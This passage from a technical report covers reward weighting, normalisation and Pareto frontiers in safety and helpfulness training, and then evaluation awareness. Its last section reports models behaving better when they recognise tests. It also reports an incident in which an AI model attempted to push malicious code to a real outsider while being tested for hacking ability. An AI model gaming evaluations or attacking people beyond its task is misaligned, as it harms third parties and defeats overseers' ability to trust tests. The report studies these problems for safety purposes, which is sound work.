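With equal weights, training favours the unsafe reply D most. D has the highest total until *w* reaches 2, where C ties with it, and D stays above the group average until *w* reaches 6. If the developer had scored helpfulness from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, C would have tied with D at a weight of 0.2. The effect of a safety weight of 1 therefore depends on how much each reward varies.

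At *w* = 2, GRPO also cannot distinguish A from B, although one is safe and the other isn't. In *BalCapRLa*, a paper on training models to caption images, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that, for continuous rewards in general, replies whose rewards sum to the same total get equal advantages. This is a defect only if the weights don't express what the developer wants, because a weighted sum treats such replies as equally good. Even a correctly applied weighted sum can miss some trade-offs, as the next section explains.

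### Normalising each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's advantage mostly follows whichever reward varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, their correlations with the advantage are 0.98 and 0.20. MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before summing them, which makes both correlations 0.71. GDPO does the same, then normalises the sums across the whole training batch.

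For the four replies above, separate normalisation with equal weights gives advantages of −0.30, −1.25, +1.25 and +0.30. The safe and helpful reply C now comes first, though the unsafe D still has a positive advantage. Ordinary GRPO would have given the same ranking with a safety weight of about 4.5, the ratio of the two standard deviations. Within one group, normalising separately is another way of choosing the weights, but the choice adapts to each prompt and no longer depends on the units of each reward.

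Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the share of output that wasn't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%, because non-Chinese text scored well on readability. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO's formula did not help (70.7%), since the more variable reward still dominated. Normalising each reward separately reduced the share to 5.6%.

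Two further tests suggest that the scale of the rewards was the problem, not GRPO's normalisation as such. With ordinary GRPO, adding a penalty for non-Chinese output reduced the share to 1.2%. In the similar task of translating into Japanese, rescaling the rewards once, with averages measured before training, worked nearly as well as rescaling them for every prompt.

Developers also do not always want rewards to have equal influence. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to follow instructions with two conflicting rewards, for quality and for length, normalising the rewards separately barely changed either score. Ordinary GRPO raised the quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.37. Ichihara and colleagues treat staying near the starting scores as the right outcome when both rewards matter, but the two methods may only have reached different trade-offs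 between quality and length. They also caution against equal weighting when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

Separate normalisation also penalises an unsafe reply more heavily when unsafe replies are rare, which may be welcome. If one reply in 16 is unsafe, its normalised safety score is −3.75, while if eight are unsafe, each gets −0.97. But if all the replies are equally safe and a noisy reward model scores them between 0.98 and 0.99, the method scales these meaningless differences up to the size of real ones.

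Two other works criticise treating all rewards alike. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregivers, lists as a limitation of GDPO that safety is just one of five normalised rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that four variants of per-reward normalisation failed to beat a baseline in which secondary rewards depended on correctness, and attributes this to correctness no longer being the dominant signal. This is weak evidence against per-reward normalisation, because one of the four runs ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable.

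### When a lower weight changes nothing

In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues directly tested whether reward weights work by training DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 should have made long replies more common. But on AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of replies over the limit changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

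Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since shortening a reply is much easier than solving a problem. In similar runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. Once every reply in a group earns the same reward, subtracting the group's mean leaves zero, so the weight has no effect. The easier reward can also be the main one. In a tool-use task that *SAW* (2026) examines, correctness levelled off early while the format of the replies was still changing. That paper's method adjusts the weights during training.

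Liu and colleagues restored control by changing the reward instead of its weight, so that a short reply earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct on AIME | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

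With the conditional reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long replies, as a developer would expect. With either reward, GDPO had higher accuracy and a smaller share of long replies than GRPO, so it did not simply trade one for the other. The accuracy margins are uncertain because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems. Under GDPO, making the reward conditional raised accuracy by 4.6 points but also raised the share of long replies by 12.1 points.

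The same method works for the four replies. If helpfulness counts only when a reply is safe, the totals are 2 + *w*, 0, 6 + *w* and 0, so an unsafe reply cannot rank first for any positive *w*. OpenAI's safe-completion training does something similar by multiplying helpfulness and safety.

### Multipliers that adjust themselves

A developer can set a target, such as violations in at most 1% of cases, instead of choosing a constraint's weight, or multiplier, by hand. The software then raises the multiplier while violations exceed the target and lowers it when they fall below the target. This works only if a larger multiplier reliably means stronger enforcement.

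Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO interferes with this. When the software sums the signals first, the multiplier λₖ on a normalised constraint effectively becomes

λₖ × (standard deviation of constraint *k*) / (standard deviation of the total)

The denominator depends on every reward and every multiplier. In the four-reply example, raising the safety weight from 2 to 10 raises its effective weight only from 0.50 to 1.12 and lowers the effective weight of helpfulness from 1.12 to 0.50.

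Girgis and colleagues argue that changing one multiplier alters the balance among all the other terms. This holds across prompts, because the shared denominator changes by different amounts depending on how the replies to each prompt vary. Within a single prompt the claim is too strong, because the denominator scales every term equally, so the ratio of safety to helpfulness in the example still rises exactly fivefold.

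Their remedy is again to normalise each signal before summing. In a simple grid world where an agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged, summing first drove violations almost to zero early in training, well below the 1% target, even though the multipliers stayed small. Normalising first let violations rise towards the target, as intended. In a driving simulation, summing first pushed the multiplier for staying within the drivable area nearly to its maximum, and the model still missed its target. Normalising first raised compliance from 88.7% to 92.8% on real scenes, but the score for progress along the route fell from 0.868 to 0.796.

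The team also trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, rewarding short replies subject to constraints on correctness and format. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

| Model size | GDPO | Constraints, summed first | Constraints, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9%, 297 | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 |
| 3B | 77.0%, 330 | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 |
| 7B | 76.8%, 127 | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 |

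The evidence of improvement is clearest for the smallest model, whose accuracy rose eight points over GDPO with replies of almost the same length. The largest model gained twelve points, but its replies were twice as long, so part of the gain may have come from trading brevity for accuracy.

### Keeping the stated weights

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and leaves the developer's weights unchanged. Like GRPO, it subtracts the group mean from the summed reward, but it then divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. For two uncorrelated rewards, the divisor is √2 regardless of their scale.

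The method does not correct badly chosen weights. In the example with *w* = 1, the unsafe reply D still has the highest advantage. The paper proves that the reward gradient for each prompt points in the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size. If two yes-or-no rewards have the same standard deviation, CorrGRPO's advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by that standard deviation. It is at most about 0.5 and much smaller when nearly all replies to a prompt get the same score, so such prompts count for less.

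Hu and colleagues trained agents with equal rewards for completing the user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a separate benchmark, the share of tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed when there was no attack fell from 64.8% to 30.0% after GRPO training, but only to 59.8% after CorrGRPO training. A joint score that counts a task only if the agent completed it and the attack failed was 42.0 before training, 31.4 after GRPO and 47.9 after CorrGRPO. GRPO made the agent worse overall on unfamiliar tasks, even though it raised the same score from 28.7 to 84.5 in the training environment.

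CorrGRPO also beat GDPO on programming problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of the test problems from its training source, compared with 16.2% for GDPO and 15.8% for GRPO. Since the update direction for each prompt is the same as in GRPO, the gain over GRPO must come from the size of the updates and how they are divided among prompts, not from a better balance between the rewards on any one prompt.

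### Optimisers that cancel scale

The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the model's weights, can also cancel the effect of a coefficient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying the whole loss by ten therefore leaves the updates almost unchanged once the average has adjusted. Capping the gradient's length, another common practice, has a similar effect whenever the cap applies. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) similarly interprets GRPO's division by the standard deviation as an automatic adjustment of the step size for each prompt.

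Only the ratios between coefficients matter under such rescaling. Raising a KL coefficient relative to the reward still has an effect if the KL term's gradient is correct, but multiplying both by ten does not. Multiplying every reward by ten does multiply CorrGRPO's advantages by ten, but with Adam and no KL penalty, most of that difference disappears in the update. Adam would also cancel most of the larger gradient that a larger β produces early in direct preference optimisation, leaving mainly β's effect on which pairs of replies get the most weight.

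## Mapping the achievable frontier

The experiments so far measure the effects of a single setting. To judge whether the resulting curve is good, a developer needs to estimate the achievable frontier by searching over other settings, methods and models.

### Dominance

Score every objective so that higher is better, for example by using the share of benign requests answered instead of the over-refusal rate. Outcome *a* then dominates outcome *b* if

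*a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every objective *i*, and *a*ⱼ > *b*ⱼ for at least one objective *j*.

*Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) distinguishes outcomes on the frontier from weakly nondominated ones. An outcome is on the frontier if no other attainable outcome is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It is weakly nondominated if no other attainable outcome is better on every objective. For example, a model that scores the maximum of 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety is weakly nondominated, because no model can score higher for helpfulness. But nobody should choose it if another model scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety.

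A basic search has five steps:

1. Fix the objectives, the test prompts and the budget before looking at any results.
2. Collect candidates, such as other system prompts, steering strengths, training checkpoints and models, and score them all on the same prompts.
3. Remove every candidate that another one dominates.
4. Score the remaining candidates again on new prompts.
5. Plot the setting's traced curve against the result.

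The fourth step is necessary because picking the best of many noisy scores favours candidates that scored well by chance. Dherin and colleagues selected optimised suffixes that reduced both errors, but fewer than half of them did so again in the final test.

### Weighted sums, floors and the Tchebycheff method

When the candidates come from training, the developer has to turn several objectives into something that training can optimise. Three common methods can give different answers. Suppose a developer can choose among three policies (versions of a model).

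| Policy | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Weighted sum | Largest weighted shortfall at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 1 | 0 | *w* | 0.5 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Strict | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* | 0.5 |

None of them dominates another. The weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, maximises

*w* · *h* + (1 − *w*) · *s*

for some *w* between 0 and 1. The larger of *w* and 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never wins, whatever the weights. It lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line between the other two. The literature calls such a point unsupported and a frontier with such a dent non-convex.

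*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) tested 99 evenly spaced weights on a non-convex trade-off curve and found that the weighted sum reached only the curve's two endpoints. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reported the same result in a small reinforcement learning task.

The ε-constraint method maximises one objective subject to a floor on the other:

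maximise *h* subject to *s* ≥ ε

A safety floor of 0.4 rules out the permissive policy, and the balanced policy is the more helpful of the remaining two. *DARC* (2026) proves that the solution to a similar problem is Pareto-optimal. Pareto-optimality requires a tie-break here: if two policies that meet the floor are equally helpful, the developer should take the safer one. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the method to language models with 1.3 billion parameters and reports outcomes that dominate those of its baselines.

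How training enforces the floor matters. Software that adjusts a multiplier λ still maximises a weighted sum, *h* + λ(*s* − 0.4), at each moment. In this example, it would jump between the permissive and strict policies as λ crossed 1 and never settle on the balanced one.

Tchebycheff scalarisation starts from an ideal point (*h*\*, *s*\*), the best value of each objective on its own. It minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

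max{*w*(*h*\* − *h*), (1 − *w*)(*s*\* − *s*)}

With an ideal point of (1, 1), the method selects the balanced policy for any *w* between 0.375 and 0.625. It can reach outcomes in dents, but it is harder to use. The ideal point is usually unknown, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses an estimate that moves as training finds better values. The maximum also has a kink where the two shortfalls are equal. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this slows convergence, so halving the error takes about four times as many steps. Smoothed versions avoid the kink. In the small reinforcement learning task, the Tchebycheff method found several outcomes in the dent but still missed part of the frontier.

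### Random mixtures

The developer could replace the balanced policy with a simpler approach, flipping a fair coin for each request to choose between the permissive and strict policies. The average outcome is then (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the balanced policy's (0.4, 0.4). If safety must average at least 0.4, the developer can use the permissive policy for 60% of requests and the strict policy for the rest. This gives (0.6, 0.4), which is 50% more helpfulness than the balanced policy provides.

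Mixing is acceptable when the developer cares about totals over many requests, a single bad answer does limited harm, and users gain nothing by trying again. A filter for rude jokes could meet these conditions, but a filter for weapon instructions doesn't, because an attacker who sends the same request five times has a 97% chance of reaching the permissive policy at least once. Assigning each user permanently to one policy prevents this only until the attacker opens more accounts, and it treats users unequally. Even if nobody would deploy a mixture, it is still a fair comparison for a claim about average rates.

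Language models sample their replies at random, so training can produce such mixtures by itself. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the KL-regularised problem becomes convex when expressed in terms of how often the model takes each action. Every Pareto-optimal outcome is then the optimum for some weighted sum of the objectives. Dents in the frontier matter more when the developer has a short list of prompts or checkpoints, uses greedy decoding, or cares about a worst case instead of an average.

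Real training may also stop short of the optimum. Klemenc and Scagliotti prove that, for almost every choice of positive weights, all optimal solutions have the same outcome. So if two training runs with the same weights end at clearly different outcomes, at least one has probably not reached the optimum. The exception is a nearly straight stretch of frontier, where very different outcomes have almost equal weighted sums.

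### Why even weights give uneven outcomes

Sweeping *w* in equal steps rarely gives equally spaced outcomes. Suppose that a prompt has one helpful reply with rewards (1, 0) and one safe reply with rewards (0, 1), and that the reference model gives each half the time. By the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, the trained model gives the helpful reply with probability

σ((2*w* − 1)/β)

At β = 0.1, five evenly spaced weights give these results:

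| Weight *w* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the helpful reply | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

A weight of 0.445 gives a probability of 0.25, and a weight of 0.555 gives 0.75. A developer who compared only *w* = 0 with *w* = 0.25 might still conclude that the weight does nothing, and one who compared only 0.25 with 0.5 might conclude that no outcome between those two results is achievable. Something similar may have contributed to the GDPO result in which lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.5 changed almost nothing.

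For a single choice among replies, Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the outcome, including its KL cost, moves along the frontier as *w* changes:

speed = (1/β) × √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) × Var(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rewards, and the variance is over the replies of the best model for that *w*. The square root is always between 0.71 and 1, so β and the variance matter most. When nearly all replies are of one kind, the variance is close to zero and the weight has little effect. When β is small, changing the weight shifts the model more abruptly from one kind of reply to another.

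Frontiers that don't follow this formula can be just as uneven. Frommann also tested a curve with no dent, and its equation implies that 52 of his 99 weights lead to one of the two endpoints.

#### SURF and SURFACE

To correct the spacing, SURF first trains a model at each of several evenly spaced weights. It adds up the distances between neighbouring outcomes to estimate what fraction of the frontier's length lies below each weight. Inverting this estimate gives new weights whose outcomes should be equally far apart on the frontier. SURF then continues training from the existing models at the new weights and repeats the cycle.

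Jiang and colleagues tested this by training the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the post. They compared SURF with evenly spaced weights, using the same amount of training per weight. The standard deviation of the gaps between outcomes, divided by the mean gap, fell from 0.65 with even weights to 0.30 with SURF. Hypervolume, a measure of overall frontier quality explained below, rose only from 3.76 to 4.03, with standard deviations above 0.3 across ten batches of test prompts. The evidence is therefore stronger for more even spacing than for a better frontier, and neither figure covers variation between training runs.

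Evenly spaced outcomes can also be misleading. In a simple treasure-hunting task, averaging the parameters of two trained models gave outcomes that were almost perfectly evenly spaced but lay below the frontier.

*SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) extends the idea to three or more objectives and lets the developer request more outcomes in a chosen region. The method estimates how much of the frontier's surface each group of weights covers, then moves the weights to match the requested distribution. In the main comparisons on standard mathematical problems, it reduced the imbalance in coverage by a median of 35.7% relative to even weights. It was also tested on simple reinforcement learning tasks, but not on language models. Improving accuracy requires many more weights as objectives are added. According to the paper's theoretical error rate, halving the remaining error takes about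 1.4 times as many weights with two objectives and 5.7 times as many with six.

### Filling in a frontier for language models

The most direct way to fill in a frontier is to train a separate model for every weighting. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation on mixed data likewise yields one operating point per run.

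Interpolation takes less compute. A "rewarded soup" trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the desired weights. A third approach trains a single model that is given the preference in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares these approaches using Llama 2 7B and proposes MAESTRO, which trains one model on all preferences but concentrates on those on which it currently performs worst. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of hypervolume over five seeds. Higher hypervolume is better.

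| Method | Approach | GPU hours | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Eleven models | 101.9 | Plotted only | Plotted only |
| Rewarded Soups | Interpolation | 18.5 | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 |
| Bone Soups | Interpolation | At least 18.8 | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Preference in prompt | 20.1 | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 |
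| Panacea | Preference in parameters | 20.4 | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 |
| MAESTRO | Preference in prompt | 9.0 | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 |

Training MAESTRO took about as much compute as one of the eleven separate runs. It led by a wide margin on both pairs of objectives, but on summarisation it tied with Bone Soups (1.48 ± 0.11 against 1.47 ± 0.03). Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without one of its steps and had to reimplement Panacea, so the original versions might do better.

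Conditioned models have two known weaknesses. First, they can learn the quirks of the reward models used in training. When Lee and colleagues scored the same replies with new reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead but Rewards-in-Context collapsed. Second, their results depend on which preferences they are trained on. Training mostly on nearly equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but reduced the frontier for humour and helpfulness to a small region.

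Interpolation doesn't guarantee that the models in between will be good. In the SURF experiment, the soup's hypervolume was only 0.75, compared with 3.76 for separately trained models, perhaps because the model was small and had little training. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports more encouraging results from merging Qwen3 models that answer directly with versions that reason at length. Some merged models dominated the originals on accuracy and efficiency, and several merging methods gave similar frontiers. But behaviour changed abruptly at some merging weights, so evenly spaced weights again gave uneven results.

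#### Preference vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two models per objective, one on the original preferences and one on the same preferences reversed. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a vector φ for that objective. The developer then adds the vectors to a base model:

θ = θ_base + η₁φ_helpful + η₂φ_harmless

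Changing η₁ and η₂ takes seconds and needs no retraining. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The two scores come from preference models, and the last column is the share of benign factual questions the model refused.

| Method | Training hours | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Benign questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 31 | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 19 | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% |
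| Preference vectors, trained with DPO | 4 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Preference vectors, trained with PPO | Not given | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

The PPO vectors dominate every other method in the table on the two scores, but they also make the model refuse seven in ten benign questions, which neither score measures. Dominance holds only for the objectives measured, so leaving out over-refusal would make the worst assistant in the table look like the best. With over-refusal included, the soup still dominates Safe-RLHF, but that is the only pair in which one method dominates the other.

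Preference vectors also interfere with one another. When Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and psychological support to a smaller model, its helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01. They chose the η values by testing several on a validation set, because no theory predicts the best ones.

### Baselines that an improvement has to beat

The weakest baseline is random refusal. Suppose that software overrides the model and refuses a random share *q* of all requests. Then

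*FA*′ = *FA* + *q*(1 − *FA*)

*H*′ = *H* + *q*(1 − *H*)

If the model refuses 10% of benign requests and 80% of harmful ones, also refusing a random 11.1% of all requests raises those rates to 20% and 82%. An intervention that results in 20% over-refusal therefore has to refuse more than 82% of harmful requests to beat random refusal. Shifting the model's refusal threshold along its equal-*d'* curve would give 90% at the same over-refusal rate, so the intervention has to exceed 90% to show better discrimination.

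This baseline changes how to interpret the *XSTest* results from the start of the report. For Mistral, random refusal with the same effect on safe questions as the guardrail prompt would have raised full refusals of unsafe questions to only about 30%, while the prompt raised them to 87.5%. For Llama 2, random refusal would have reached 98.2% and the prompt reached 99.5%, a difference of fewer than three questions out of 200.

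A developer should also compare an improvement with alternatives that take little effort:

- **Mixtures of existing models.** Any point on the straight line between two known operating points is available by random choice between them.
- **The old method at a different setting.** A new prompt should beat the old one at the same over-refusal, not just at the old one's default.
- **An earlier checkpoint.** In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, stopping sooner did as well as a KL penalty.
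- **Another model of similar cost.** In the 13-model study, the choice of model mattered far more than the system prompt.

Each alternative should get as much tuning as the new method. If researchers try twenty settings of the new method and only one of an alternative, the new method will often look better by luck alone.

### Comparing whole curves

Hypervolume summarises a set of outcomes in one number. With two objectives, each outcome is one corner of a rectangle, and the opposite corner is a reference point chosen to be a poor outcome. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. Adding an outcome that dominates existing ones always increases the hypervolume, provided the new outcome is better than the reference point on both objectives.

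The choice of reference point can determine which method ranks higher. Suppose method A achieves (0.6, 0.6), while method B achieves (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9).

| Reference point | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.13 |

A reference point close to the outcomes favours balance, and a distant one favours extremes. Lee and colleagues set the reference point by taking the lowest value of each objective across all the methods compared and subtracting a tenth of the range. Under this rule, A beats B by 0.13 to 0.08. Adding a useless third method that scores (0, 0) moves the reference point, and B then wins by 0.62 to 0.48. The rule probably doesn't explain MAESTRO's lead on harmlessness and helpfulness, because MAESTRO's plotted curve lies outside the others. Still, developers should fix the reference point in advance and try more than one.

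A single extreme outcome can also raise hypervolume. In a simulated running task in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two methods were about equally good on average across preferences, but one had a higher hypervolume because it reached further towards one extreme. In one SURFACE experiment, the method that covered the frontier best had less than a tenth of another method's hypervolume. Hypervolume also cannot detect a model that ignores the requested preference.

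The developer can plot the share of harmful requests each method refuses against its over-refusal rate, then choose an over-refusal rate, such as 5%, and compare the methods there. The methods should have had the same total budget, including failed and discarded runs, and should use the same amount of compute per reply.

An uncertainty band shows whether the gap between the curves is larger than noise. The developer draws a new set of test prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes both curves. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences at each over-refusal rate forms the band. Using the same prompts for both methods narrows the band, because hard prompts affect both. The band reflects only variation from the choice of prompts, so measuring variation between training runs requires training each method several times.

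### What a search cannot rule out

A search can prove that a setting was below the frontier by finding an outcome that dominates its operating point. If the search finds none, the setting may still be below the frontier, because the result covers only the methods tried at the available budget.

The single MAESTRO model matched or exceeded the separately trained models, which Lee and colleagues treat as an ideal because each one optimises exactly the weighting it is tested on. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports a better frontier than separate weighted-sum training, using a method that adapts to the gradients of the different rewards. A developer who had stopped at the eleven separate runs would have been wrong to call their curve the frontier, despite having good theoretical reasons to do so.

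Whether a trade-off exists can depend on how long the search runs. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves the software around a language model and scores each version on two objectives. On one coding benchmark, early generations had two versions that each beat the other on one objective. In the last generation, a single version was best on both.

The same limit applies to measures of distance from the frontier. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) uses inverted generational distance, which averages the distance from points on a reference frontier to the nearest outcome the method found. For language models, that reference must come from earlier searches, so a distance of zero means only that the method has matched their results. Jiang and colleagues left this measure out of their language-model experiment because a sufficiently detailed reference frontier would have required too much computation.

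## Safety gains that come from test recognition or general capability

Comparing outcomes on a frontier is useful only if a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, may behave better than usual during the test. An intervention that makes this recognition more common can therefore lower the measured rate of bad behaviour without changing how the model acts in deployment.

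Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of test scenarios as tests. It misbehaves in a share *b*₁ of those and a share *b*₀ of the others. The measured rate is

*q* · *b*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *b*₀

If *b*₁ is 2% and *b*₀ is 20%, raising *q* from 10% to 80% lowers the measured rate from 18.2% to 5.6%. A model that never suspects a test in real use would still misbehave in 20% of comparable situations. Repeating the test with more scenarios would only confirm the lower rate, because the model does misbehave less in tests.

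### How training could increase recognition

Safety training often rewards a model for behaving well in invented scenarios. The model can earn that reward by never taking the bad action, or by avoiding it only when the scenario looks invented. If every training scenario looks invented, both habits earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the first over the second.

Some evidence suggests that training strengthens test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. Before any fine-tuning, 0.9% of the 32-billion-parameter version's replies to an honesty benchmark showed some sign that the model thought it was being evaluated. The share rose to 3.4% after fine-tuning on demonstrations and to 6.1% after training for reasoning, although nearly all the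 signs at that stage were weak or ambiguous.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a more direct test from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, the testing report Anthropic published when it released the model. Anthropic identified internal features that had become much more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fake or fictional content. Steering against the feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more, so part of its good behaviour in those tests seems to have depended on that feature. Steering can disturb a model in unrelated ways, so the increase in misbehaviour doesn't exactly measure the effect of recognition.

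Test recognition has become common in newer models. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internals review transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of them, a judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But the model's system card gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed its behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the terms above, the 43% helps estimate *q*, but a developer also needs *b*₀.

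### The replay of a security incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model had internet access in these runs, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

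Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were simulated. If a mistaken belief caused the attack, better information should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted its code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, and the team added evidence to that summary that the project's maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

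With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when questioned, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25. A developer who tested the evidence about the maintainer only by questioning the model would have wrongly concluded that the evidence made the model much safer.

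The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for runs in which it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
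| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better aligned or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

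The formula gives a rough limit on how much recognition could explain. Suppose Mythos 5.1 attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it doesn't suspect an alignment test, and never attacks when it does. To bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to suspect a test in more than 99% of runs, whether or not it wrote this down. If it suspected a test less often than that, some of the improvement must have another cause. But a model that suspected a test in 90% of runs, and never attacked in those, could attack in 3% of the rest and produce the same 0.3%. Its attack rate in real use could then be ten times the measured rate.

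A model may also attack because it believes its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, in which case the test would overstate the danger. This matters most for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with less than 10% for Mythos 5 and most of the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Astra's attacks broke the rules of its task even if the outsiders were simulated.

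### When recognition makes no difference

Test recognition can accompany good behaviour without causing it. A model that thinks carefully about its situation may be more likely both to notice that a scenario is artificial and to see that an action is wrong. Recognition and good behaviour would then be correlated in test results, and the good behaviour would carry over to real use.

Several results support the possibility that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026)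 used steering to suppress test recognition in two models. Neither became more inclined to protect itself from replacement or shutdown, although both should have if recognition had been hiding such a tendency.

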